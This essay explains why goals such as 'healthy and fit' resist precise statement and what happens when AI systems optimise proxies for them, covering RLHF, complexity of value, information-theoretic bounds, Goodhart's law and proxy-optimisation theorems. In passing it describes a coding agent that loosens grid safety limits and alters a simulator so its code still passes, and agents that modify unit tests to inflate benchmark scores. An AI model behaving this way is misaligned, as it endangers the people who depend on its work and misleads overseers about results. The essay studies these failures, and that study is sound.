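# Goals that resist simple statement: can AI systems help people pursue them without replacing them with proxies?

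## What kinds of goals resist simple statement, and why?

A goal resists simple statement when the person who has it cannot say, in a few sentences, what would count as reaching it. Raising a child well and being healthy are both goals of this kind. People pursue such goals for years without defining them, adjusting their approach as they go. The lack of a definition starts to matter when they delegate part of the pursuit. An AI system, like a trainer or an employee, needs something to act on, such as an instruction, a score, or a set of examples, and whatever the person supplies may leave out much of what they wanted.

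A person's *held goal* is the goal she actually has, including the parts she has never put into words. Her *stated goal* is the words, ratings or instructions she uses to convey it. A *proxy* is a simpler objective or measure that someone pursues in place of the held goal.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes wanting to be "healthy and fit", by which he meant something hard to express: feeling good in his body, carrying out complicated movements comfortably, and losing the clumsiness left by too many hours at a laptop. Suppose an office worker has the same goal and asks an AI assistant to help her with it over a year. She types only "healthy and fit", so that is her stated goal. Her held goal has roughly four parts: walking, skilled movement, rest and time with friends.

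The obvious proxy is a daily step count, because her phone already records one. Nguyen accepts such proxies as long as the person keeps checking them against what she really wants, since nobody can act on a vague ideal in the rush of an ordinary day. But a step counter doesn't measure the pleasure of skilful motion, the company of a team or the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake. Nguyen describes a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not walked enough that day. The office worker, too, would get almost no steps from a long dinner with friends or a day spent resting a sore knee.

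### What an AI system acts on

Engineers often give an AI system its objective in the form of a number. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and developers train or set the system to make that number large. For the office worker one might write

R = w₁ × walking + w₂ × skilled movement + w₃ × rest + w₄ × time with friends,

where each weight w fixes how much one unit of that part is worth. If steps are the unit of walking, the step count is the special case in which w₁ is one and the other weights are zero. Even the full formula takes a good deal for granted. It assumes that each part has a measure, and that a unit of one part always trades against a unit of another at the same rate.

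Hardly anyone could write down by hand a reward function for good answers to questions about back pain. Developers instead estimate one from people's choices, ratings or comparisons, a practice known as *preference learning*. Its best-known form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train the language models behind chat assistants. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. Then they fit a *reward model*, a learned reward function r that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the judgements. In the usual version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

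1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that A wins about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The people who make these comparisons mostly don't know the office worker. They usually decide within minutes which of two answers about exercise looks better, but it may take a year to find out whether the advice was good. This delay between an action and the outcomes that show whether it was a good one is called the *horizon*.

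### Too many details

Much of what the office worker has left out is ordinary information. Her left knee hurts on long descents, she dislikes gyms, and on Thursdays she eats with her parents. An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves open something the result depends on, and "help me get healthy and fit" leaves all of this open. If the assistant proposes a hilly run on Thursday evening, she can say at once what is wrong with it, because she already knew these facts and just had no reason to mention them.

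Here more words do help. She can write a longer message, answer questions or give the assistant her calendar. She could put every relevant fact into words, but which facts are relevant depends on the suggestion. The knee comes to mind when she sees the hill. If she tried to list everything in advance, she would forget many of the relevant facts and include others that never matter.

### Tacit knowledge

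Ease of movement, by contrast, is hard for the office worker to describe if the assistant asks, though she will know it when she feels it.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and even with an entirely wrong idea of how she does it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist has focal awareness of the ride as a whole, but only subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular acts she relies on. She knows those acts through what they contribute to the ride. If she turned her whole attention to them, her riding would break down.

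In his account, recognition works the same way. People pick out an acquaintance at a glance, but any description they can give would also fit many other people. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but used the picture as only one clue among several.

Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they cannot fully describe, because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instruction. If she succeeds, she has discovered for herself something the teacher could not tell her. He also cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. A person's account of what she is responding to can therefore be mistaken as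 well as incomplete. If the office worker says she enjoyed a dance class because of the music, she may be wrong about the reason.

Polanyi was writing about knowledge, not goals, but his point carries over to the extent that a person recognises success by features she cannot list, as seems true of feeling at ease in one's body. This suggests she could show what she wants rather than describe it, using a film of someone moving the way she would like to move, or a note after each session on whether it felt right. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, though never all of them. The limit is on what a person can put into words, so a system that learns from her reactions might pick up regularities she has never noticed.

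### Thick concepts

The office worker also wants to rest without being lazy. "Lazy" is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone lazy describes how he spends his time and criticizes him for it. The term comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples include "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". Williams observed that whether such words apply depends on the facts, so a speaker can use them wrongly. He also observed that they guide action, because if an act would be brutal, that usually gives someone a reason not to do it.

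Calling someone "lazy" both describes and criticizes them. If the description were neutral and could be separated from the criticism, an engineer could put it into a reward function, perhaps as a number of inactive hours a week. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare analysed such "thick" words in roughly this way, as a description with a prescription attached. Bernard Williams replied that there is no reason to expect a neutral description to cover the same cases, because how speakers apply a word to a new case depends on the interest that gives the word its point. For example, spending Sunday on the sofa after a week of illness isn't lazy, but spending the same number of hours there instead of helping a friend move house as promised is.

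Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the main positions. Philippa Foot held that a plain description is enough to show that at least one thick word applies: whatever causes offence by indicating lack of respect is rude. John McDowell argued, in opposition, that an outsider with no grasp of a community's evaluative outlook could not work out which new cases its members would group together. Stephan Burton offered a way to keep description and evaluation separate. On his analysis, "selfish" means, roughly, bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Which instances are bad depends on details of the case that are not part of the word's meaning. The encyclopedia also notes that failure to write down an analysis does not prove that none exists.

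The difference between Burton's view and Williams's matters less for the assistant than one might expect, because on both views a neutral description fixed in advance will not separate lazy Sundays from restful ones. Adding more neutral facts about sofas and hours would therefore help little. The assistant would do better to understand why she minds laziness, perhaps by talking through a few cases with her. Williams did not think this required sharing her values. He thought an insightful observer could learn to anticipate how people use a thick word if he grasped its evaluative point in imagination. If an assistant can do the same, it can learn more from "don't let me get lazy" than from a table of hours.

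### No common scale

The office worker has Friday evening free and can spend it either at a dance class or at dinner with an old friend. The formula for R above would compare the two by converting both into points. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* does much to clarify whether any such conversion exists. In her usage, two things are *incommensurable* when no single unit measures the value of both, as kilograms measure the mass of both a stick and a billiard ball. They are *incomparable* when no comparison of value holds between them at all.

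Chang shows that values can be compared even when they have no shared unit, a distinction writers often miss. Justice and mercy have no shared unit, yet a state policy of proportional punishment plainly does more for the state's political legitimacy than one parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Similarly, the office worker can be sure that her sister's wedding matters more than an afternoon walk without knowing how many walks it is worth. The weights w₁ to w₄ may not exist, in which case she could not state them however long she talked.

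Chang also questions whether options can always be put in order, which a reward function must do even if its numbers need not measure a quantity of value. *Human in the Loop!* defines a hard choice as one between options that are *on a par*, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Each is better in some respects, and overall they lie in the same neighbourhood of value.

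A standard test for telling parity from equality is to improve one option slightly. Suppose neither the dance class nor the dinner seems better to the office worker. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the class, such as a slightly shorter bus ride, would make it the better choice, but often it doesn't. No reward function that gives each option a single number can reproduce this pattern, because if r(class) is neither above nor below r(dinner), the two are equal, and any increase in r(class) puts it ahead. The same problem arises with reward models. When people's judgements split evenly between two answers, the best-fitting scores are equal, whether the answers were equally good, on a par, or just hard to judge.

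John Broome does not accept that parity exists. He argues that apparent failures of comparison are cases of vagueness, in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better. His argument assumes that the slightest asymmetry between two options settles which is better, as the slightest extra weight tips a pair of scales. Chang replies that this is plausible only for things that come in units, and it is hard to believe that all values do.

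The disagreement affects what a machine should do when it faces such a choice. Chang allows it to toss a coin if the choice is merely vague or uncertain, but she holds that being on a par never justifies a coin toss. She wants designers to build systems that recognise hard choices and bring in the person. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said that forcing a ranking on such options itself distorts values, and that people should resolve hard choices by committing to an option. That seems right for deciding whether to give up a weekly evening with friends for a training course. It is less persuasive for Friday's class and dinner, because an assistant that referred every such choice back to its user would soon be no help.

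### Goals still being formed

Sometimes a goal is hard to state because the person has not yet settled what would count as reaching it. For the first two decades of his life, Nguyen thought of exercise as running miles on a treadmill to burn calories. When he later took up rock climbing, he adopted the goal most beginners adopt, moving up the agreed scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He flourished when he began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could. He draws on Elijah Millgram, who holds that people try out goals and learn from interest or boredom whether the goals suit them.

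If the younger Nguyen had described his fitness goal to an assistant at great length, he would have described treadmills in detail. Saying more does not help with this kind of goal, and it can do harm, because a long, precise statement looks like a reason to stop exploring. The person needs things to try and the freedom to change her mind.

The five difficulties can look alike to an assistant, because in each the user gives a short or vague answer, but a remedy for one may backfire on another. Asking twenty more questions would bring out the bad knee and the Thursday dinners. But if the assistant asked the office worker that many questions about what she hopes to get from dancing, which she has never done, it would mostly be inviting her to make something up. And if a form requires a number for how many steps an hour with friends is worth, she will probably enter one, and the assistant will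 have no way to tell whether it means anything.

### Easy goals, and the effect of a long horizon

Goals that are easy to state lack these features. A traveller who wants the cheapest train that arrives before noon has a goal with few relevant details and a test that anyone with a timetable can apply. Winning a game of chess and reaching the next climbing grade are similar goals. They can still be hard to achieve, since beating the world champion at chess is as simple to state as beating a child. They can also be only part of what a person wants. A climber chasing the next grade presumably hopes to enjoy climbing as well.

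Some goals are easy to state because somebody designed them to be. Nguyen points out that institutions want measures they can apply in the same way everywhere and add up across many people, which pushes them towards what is easy to count. Manufacturers know how to make a watch that counts steps but not one that tracks spiritual renewal. So when an assistant looks for something definite to pursue on the office worker's behalf, the available measures will mostly cover things that are easy to measure, whether or not they are central to what she wants.

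A long horizon makes all five difficulties worse. Details go out of date as the knee heals or a friend moves away. Ease of movement may take months to arrive, and until then she can't recognise it and tell the assistant that it was on the right track. Her sense of what counts as lazy may shift with a new job or a new baby. Trade-offs also add up. Skipping one dinner for a walk does little harm, but skipping forty lets a friendship lapse, even though she never chose that. A goal that is still being formed has a whole year to turn into a different one.

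Learning from results becomes harder too. If the assistant makes one suggestion a day, it will have made 365 by the time she can say whether the year went well, and her verdict will not show which of them helped. The step count is available every evening. Nguyen advises anyone using such a proxy to stop after a few months and ask whether their body is performing better and feels less broken. He has also heard many people say that they started wearing a step counter for health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten the larger goal. He calls this change *value capture*.

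## How much would a person have to say for an AI to have the goal right?

Suppose the office worker tried to describe what she means by "healthy and fit" so fully that an assistant could pursue it for years without checking with her again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that an equally complete description of human values in general would have to be very long. His claim is known as *complexity of value*.

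### Complexity of value

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, claims that no short computer program picks out the outcomes people would want. It states this in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses has high complexity, since there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that can print it.

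The Arbital article starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It argues that shortening the list by treating some items as only means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness, works only while the system has little power. If the system can make only small changes, adding some freedom may be a good way to make people happier. A system that could do almost anything would get more happiness from a huge number of brains set permanently to bliss, and it would have no use for freedom.

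A programmer who asks for "worthwhile happiness" has similar trouble. In Arbital's illustration, the AI first proposes a universe filled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer objects that the person's relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply.

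Some clever principle might still generate all these facts. Arbital doubts it because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so hardly any string of 1,000 bytes has a description even ten bytes shorter. (The article puts the share at under one in 1,024, which is true, but counting the shorter strings gives about one in 10²⁴.) This counting argument applies to strings drawn at random, and human values did not arise that way. A table of planetary positions over a century would fill many books, yet a few equations generate it. Arbital concedes that no single proof rules out every proposed principle. Without the counting argument, the case against such a principle rests mostly on Frankena's list and on the failure of past attempts, such as Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure.

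The article also claims that value is *fragile*, meaning that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. Its example is a definition of a good life that leaves out only the need for someone to be conscious of living it. That omission would remove all the value, but it is about the worst one possible. The office worker would have a slightly worse year if her list left out her dislike of gyms, though she might end up injured if it left out rest altogether.

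The claim is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns an AI whose makers must finish specifying its goal at the start, with no further access to people. Arbital sets aside "meta" solutions, in which programmers give the AI a procedure for finding out what people want, such as asking when a request is ambiguous. A reader commenting below the article thought this left little of practical interest, since people need something indirect anyway unless they are ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification. The reader argued that this would be true even if everyone were certain they wanted only to produce as much diamond as possible. Someone replied that the claim matters for modest tasks, because a person who wants an AI to paint all the cars pink must still convey that it shouldn't go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars.

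### Measuring what the designer conveys

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem about how much a person would have to say. Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. A reward function r*, with values between −1 and 1, represents what the designer wants and corresponds to the held goal. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything a software agent observes while it is in use. The designer cannot write r* out, so the agent receives a proxy, r̂, which could be code, a reward model, or a score derived from written principles. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected score on r̂.

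The designer has to choose r̂ without knowing what the environment will permit. Marklund and colleagues call an objective like r̂ *consequentialist* because it scores only outcomes, never the actions that led to them. A system trained to imitate human actions has a different kind of objective, which their theorem does not cover.

The *mutual information* between r* and r̂, written I(r*; r̂), measures how much the designer has conveyed. It is the average amount by which knowing r̂ reduces uncertainty about r*. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the agent builds r̂ from that message alone, k must be at least I(r*; r̂). If the message's length can vary with its content, the average length could be slightly less than I(r*; r̂), but only by about 22 bits when I(r*;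 r̂) is two million bits.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, mutual information depends on what the listener believed beforehand. A nurse already knows that fever is a bad sign, so she learns nothing from hearing it, but she does learn something from hearing which patient has a fever.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One, *contemporary value*, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about either the designer's preferences or the environment. They give the example of a humanoid robot that is controlled by an untrained neural network and falls over and lies there, useless but harmless.

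*Primordial value* is the best expected result from an agent that knows its environment thoroughly but maximises a reward function containing no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised some arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever pattern scored highest, and there is little reason to expect that people could live in that world. An untrained robot would not do this damage because it knows nothing about the world.

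They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these baselines. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value itself, in which case performing slightly worse than the fallen robot would be catastrophic. The term can therefore cover much more than disasters.

Their main example is closer to the everyday meaning. A utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This leaves the grid at serious risk of a huge blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it had seen them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many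 possible tricks to list in advance.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 sets a minimum on the information r̂ must carry if the agent's expected performance is to reach the safety threshold T:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(T, B).

B is a baseline, the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, applied here to two biased coins:

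D(T, B) = T log₂(T / B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T) / (1 − B)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, this comes to 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. Roughly, if one outcome in a hundred is good, 2.33 bits are enough to pick a good one half the time. Picking a good one every time would take log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

The other factor depends on *attainability*. Each outcome has some chance of being achieved by a fully informed agent that tries to bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest of these chances is p. Since an outcome is an entire history, down to the last log entry, even a very capable agent could hardly count on producing a particular one. The minimum is 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million, and 2.3 trillion bits if p is one in a trillion.

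At eight bits a character, 2.3 million bits is around 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, which the office worker could conceivably write. The larger figure is around 50 billion words, which would take her about 600 years to dictate without a break. The real totals would be higher, because English is repetitive and each character carries fewer than eight bits of information. For the grid's coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

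A simplified case from the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Sort all outcomes at random into a million groups. The environment will permit outcomes from only one group, and the designer must write r̂ before learning which. The agent will then choose the outcome in that group that scores highest on r̂. So r̂ has to rank a good outcome first in every group, which takes an average of 2.33 bits per group. In this model, the values of outcomes in one group give no information about values in the others, so specifying a good outcome for one group doesn't reduce the bits needed for the next, and the total is a million times 2.33 bits. The designer is in effect writing a list of acceptable outcomes long enough that at least one will turn out to be possible.

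Attainability accounts for almost all of the total. Lowering the baseline from one in a hundred to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 to 9 bits, but lowering p by the same factor multiplies the total by ten thousand.

### Do real preferences fit the theorem?

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent learns nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human preferences are not like this. If the office worker would hate a year of dawn gym sessions, she would also hate a year that differed only in the colour of one towel. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 partly relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into fixed groups that the agent knows in advance. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the agent still learns nothing about one group's value from another's. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of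 landing anywhere in the most attainable group.

Nobody can bring about one exact year, but a good trainer can fairly reliably bring about some year in which the office worker walks several times a week without pain. If the office worker valued all such years equally, p would be close to one and the theorem would require only two or three bits.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps this much. They consider the special case in which each policy leads to exactly one outcome and the members of a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to attain than any one of its members, and p stays tiny. They describe this case as an extreme form of the natural expectation that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But that expectation fails whenever people are indifferent to something the agent can't control. The office worker, for example,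 may not care whether June is wet or dry. A group containing both outcomes is attainable whatever the weather, though each outcome is attainable in only one kind of June.

How much a person would have to say therefore depends on how finely people's preferences divide up the possibilities. The older arguments for complexity of value, unlike the theorem, suggest that any broad, easily described group of possibilities will contain some terrible ones. For example, the years of painless walking include one in which the assistant has talked the office worker into leaving her job and dropping her friends. Finding out how common such cases are would require measuring people's preferences, whereas Marklund and colleagues assume a structure for them. They also assume that what the designer values is independent of what the environment makes attainable, although people often form their goals around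 what seems possible.

The abstract extends the theorem's results to any objective that modern industrial development produces, but the conclusion qualifies this. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change, and such a model is not explicitly maximising a reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it nevertheless behaves as if it were. They also leave open how far an agent could avoid catastrophe by updating its objective as it goes, through feedback or by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. They expect this to reduce what the designer must say at the start, but they prove nothing about how much.

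### When a few bits are enough

A designer who can convey only a little may still get useful help, provided the agent doesn't push too hard. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to score well on its objective. Marklund and colleagues model it by starting from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies available to someone with no information. The agent then moves to the mixture P that maximises

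λ × (expected score on r̂) − D(P, P₀),

where D measures how far P has moved from the starting mixture and λ sets the pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays where it began. Suppose there are two policies in the mixture and one scores a point higher on r̂. At λ = 1 the agent chooses the higher-scoring policy 73 per cent of the time, and at λ = 10 practically always.

Their Theorem 3, "Goldilocks' law", holds that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value, provided only that the policies in the starting mixture sometimes differ in true value. They prove this by building a proxy from a faint copy of r* plus random noise. The noise is as likely to raise a good policy's score as a bad one's, so on average a small amount of optimisation follows the faint signal and improves the result.

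The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but gives no method for finding it and no minimum size for the improvement. The proof also assumes random noise of an unusually convenient kind. A step count's errors are systematic because it always undervalues rest and dinner, and the proof doesn't show that a proxy with such errors will help, even under light pressure.

Developers already limit optimisation pressure, commonly by keeping a language model close to its pretrained state during reinforcement learning or by stopping the training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also restrict how much good a system can do.

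### A listener who already shares the concepts

If the office worker asks an old friend to get her out of the house more without wearing her out, one sentence is enough because the friend already knows what tiredness is like and what a pleasant evening involves. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may also need to be told very little.

Matthew Barnett (2023) made this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, using GPT-4, released that March. He contrasted GPT-4 with the genie in Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In the essay, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the genie throws her out of the building. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, but the wish left that out. Barnett observed that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives reasonable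 answers about which outcomes are good or bad. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model about any outcome and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. A programmer could then replace the long definition with an instruction to consult the model.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that this missed their point, because they had never argued that an AI would fail to understand human values. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that "the hard bit is in making it care." MIRI's research agenda had illustrated the difference with contraception. People have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. An AI could likewise work out what its makers intended without being motivated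 to pursue it.

Barnett accepted the distinction and did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argued that MIRI had expected trouble with two separate tasks, specifying a function that matches human judgement and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier than MIRI had thought. He cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and a 2017 talk in which Soares described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. A year later, Barnett admitted that careless wording had led readers to misunderstand him. He restated his main point that language models generally carry out instructions as people intend them, which people would not have expected from the old thought experiments about rigidly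 literal machines.

He seems to be right about that. A current assistant can help someone get fit without first being given a definition of happiness. But a good answer about what people value is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act on its own, so MIRI's distinction also holds.

The ease of instructing a language model does not contradict Marklund and colleagues either. In their model, the message includes everything through which r̂ depends on r*. A language model's training text is full of people's advice, complaints and regrets, so it counts as part of the message, along with whatever the user types. One sentence from the office worker can be enough even if the full requirement is millions of bits, because other people have already supplied most of them. Neither Barnett nor Marklund and colleagues estimate how many of those bits the training text provides.

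It is less clear that a powerful agent could safely maximise a model's judgements. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement, which seems fair for the situations people usually meet. But an agent searching for the highest possible score would consider outcomes that nobody has described, and it would need to find only one that the model badly overrated. For such an agent, the model's judgement is another proxy, and the theorem applies to it as to any other r̂ if the preferences have the structure that Marklund and colleagues assume.

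More recent evidence comes from coding agents that improved their benchmark scores by modifying unit tests, the small checks programmers use to see whether code works. Marklund and colleagues cite Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) on this behaviour. A model that can write the code almost certainly has the information that the tests are there to check it, so this is evidence that good understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agents also exploited a flawed measure of success, which was the original worry about badly specified objectives.

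Using a language model would shorten some parts of the office worker's message much more than others. Its training probably covered what people generally mean by "lazy" and why steep descents are bad for sore knees. She would still have to tell it that her left knee hurts and that she eats with her parents on Thursdays, or give it access to records that show this. The theorem doesn't cover goals she is still forming, because it assumes that an r* already exists and gives every outcome a number.

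## What happens when an AI optimises a proxy for the goal?

Suppose the office worker's assistant chooses her step count as its target. This may help her for a while, since a plan that gets her walking more will often make her fitter. But it becomes a problem if the assistant keeps raising the count after extra steps have stopped helping.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Goodhart's law* is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

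*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest score also selects for errors that inflate it. The week with the most recorded steps was probably an active one, but the office worker's phone may also have counted the jolts of a bus as steps. Every inexact measure has this problem, though high-scoring weeks are still better than average.

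In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions stops holding at the extremes. Walking more may make her feel better between 4,000 and 10,000 steps a day, but at 40,000 her knee gives out.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure breaks its correlation with the goal. Perhaps she walks more in weeks when she has slept well. If the assistant gets her to pace the corridor at midnight, her step count goes up but her sleep gets worse.

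*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If she chooses whichever exercise app reports the most steps, app makers have a reason to inflate their step counts.

### Hours taken from whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without noise or an adversary, because time and money are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes. A person wants more of every attribute but can't have unlimited amounts of them all. Her true utility depends on all L attributes, but she can tell a robot about only some of them, and the robot's proxy depends only on those. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

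Suppose the office worker has 16 free hours a week to divide among walking, skilled movement, rest and friends. Let the true value of a week be the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so that the first hour of any activity adds more value than the eighth. The assistant's proxy adds up only the square roots for walking and skilled movement. She starts with one hour each of walking and skilled movement, and seven hours each of rest and friends.

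| Walking | Skilled movement | Rest | Friends | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5.29 | 7.29 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

The assistant improves her week until she spends four hours on each activity. After that, her week gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. At seven hours each of walking and skilled movement, her week is only as good as it was at the start. Giving up her last hour of rest and her last hour with friends lowers the true value by 1.63 and raises the proxy by only 0.37.

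Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. The reason is that if the office worker still had an hour of rest, the assistant could turn it into an hour of walking and score higher, so its changes would not yet have settled.

That alone doesn't make the final state bad, because the omitted attributes might matter very little. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually takes true utility down to any given level. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Also, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a *compact* set, which here means one that includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, compactness means that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible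 or bad. This is typical where returns diminish, so that each further unit of an attribute adds less or takes more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without compactness, this outcome isn't guaranteed.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the system optimises a proxy that includes only two of these, total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two are chosen.

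The 16-hour example meets the conditions of Theorem 1 but not those of Theorem 2. Nobody can rest for fewer than zero hours, and a sum of square roots can't go below zero, so the damage is limited. Other parts of life can get much worse than that, as when an old friendship turns into a feud.

### When is the result worse than doing nothing?

A person deciding whether to use an assistant would naturally compare the result with leaving things as they are. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition for this comparison. It is too weak because an omitted attribute may reach its minimum before the person ends up worse off than at the start. In his example, someone who starts with two units of happiness and two of beauty ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a slight improvement in total. The condition is also too strong because it rules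 out every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can plainly fail even when utility has such a limit.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, the condition implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave the person worse off than when she started.

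The office worker's week meets the condition. If she gave up rest entirely, she could do no better than spend five hours and twenty minutes on each of the other three activities, for a true value of 6.93, compared with 7.29 for her present week. Any proxy that ignores rest will therefore harm her if the assistant optimises it fully.

Her neighbour, who spends all 16 hours on the sofa, starts at 4. Optimising the proxy that counts only walking and skilled movement, even to the extreme, would still raise him to 5.66. Crude measures are safer for people whose lives are already badly out of balance, which may be partly why step counters have a good reputation.

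Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, not numerical utilities. Neth allows the ranking to have gaps, so the argument still works for someone who finds a dance class and a dinner on a par. Theorem 1 concerns only where the process ends, so it can't be used to predict when the harm will begin.

Neth also points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy can be sensitive to every attribute and still be too simple, for example because it adds up amounts that ought to have different weights. Suppose the assistant counts all four parts of the office worker's goal but simply adds up the hours. Every full week then scores 16, whether it is balanced or spent entirely on walking. If an hour of walking counts for one per cent more than an hour of anything else, the assistant will fill all 16 hours with walking. The true value of that week is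 4, lower than the 5.66 she got from the proxy that ignored rest and friends.

### Proxies that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper proves that, when the feasible states are bounded, optimising some tradeoff proxy will drive true value down to a level η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a true value that low.

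In the office worker's case, the frontier consists of the weeks that use the full 16 hours. The worst of these contain a single activity and are worth 4, so an assistant that gives some weight to all four parts can't take her below 4, however badly it weights them. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose AI manager values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With unlucky weights, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many bad meals as it can.

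Other results in the paper concern an agent that must pass a test before release. People give each state in a finite set X of possible states a value between 0 and 1, and the agent has its own value function. Its developers release it if the two functions disagree on no more than a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's function *catastrophic* if the expected human value falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit.

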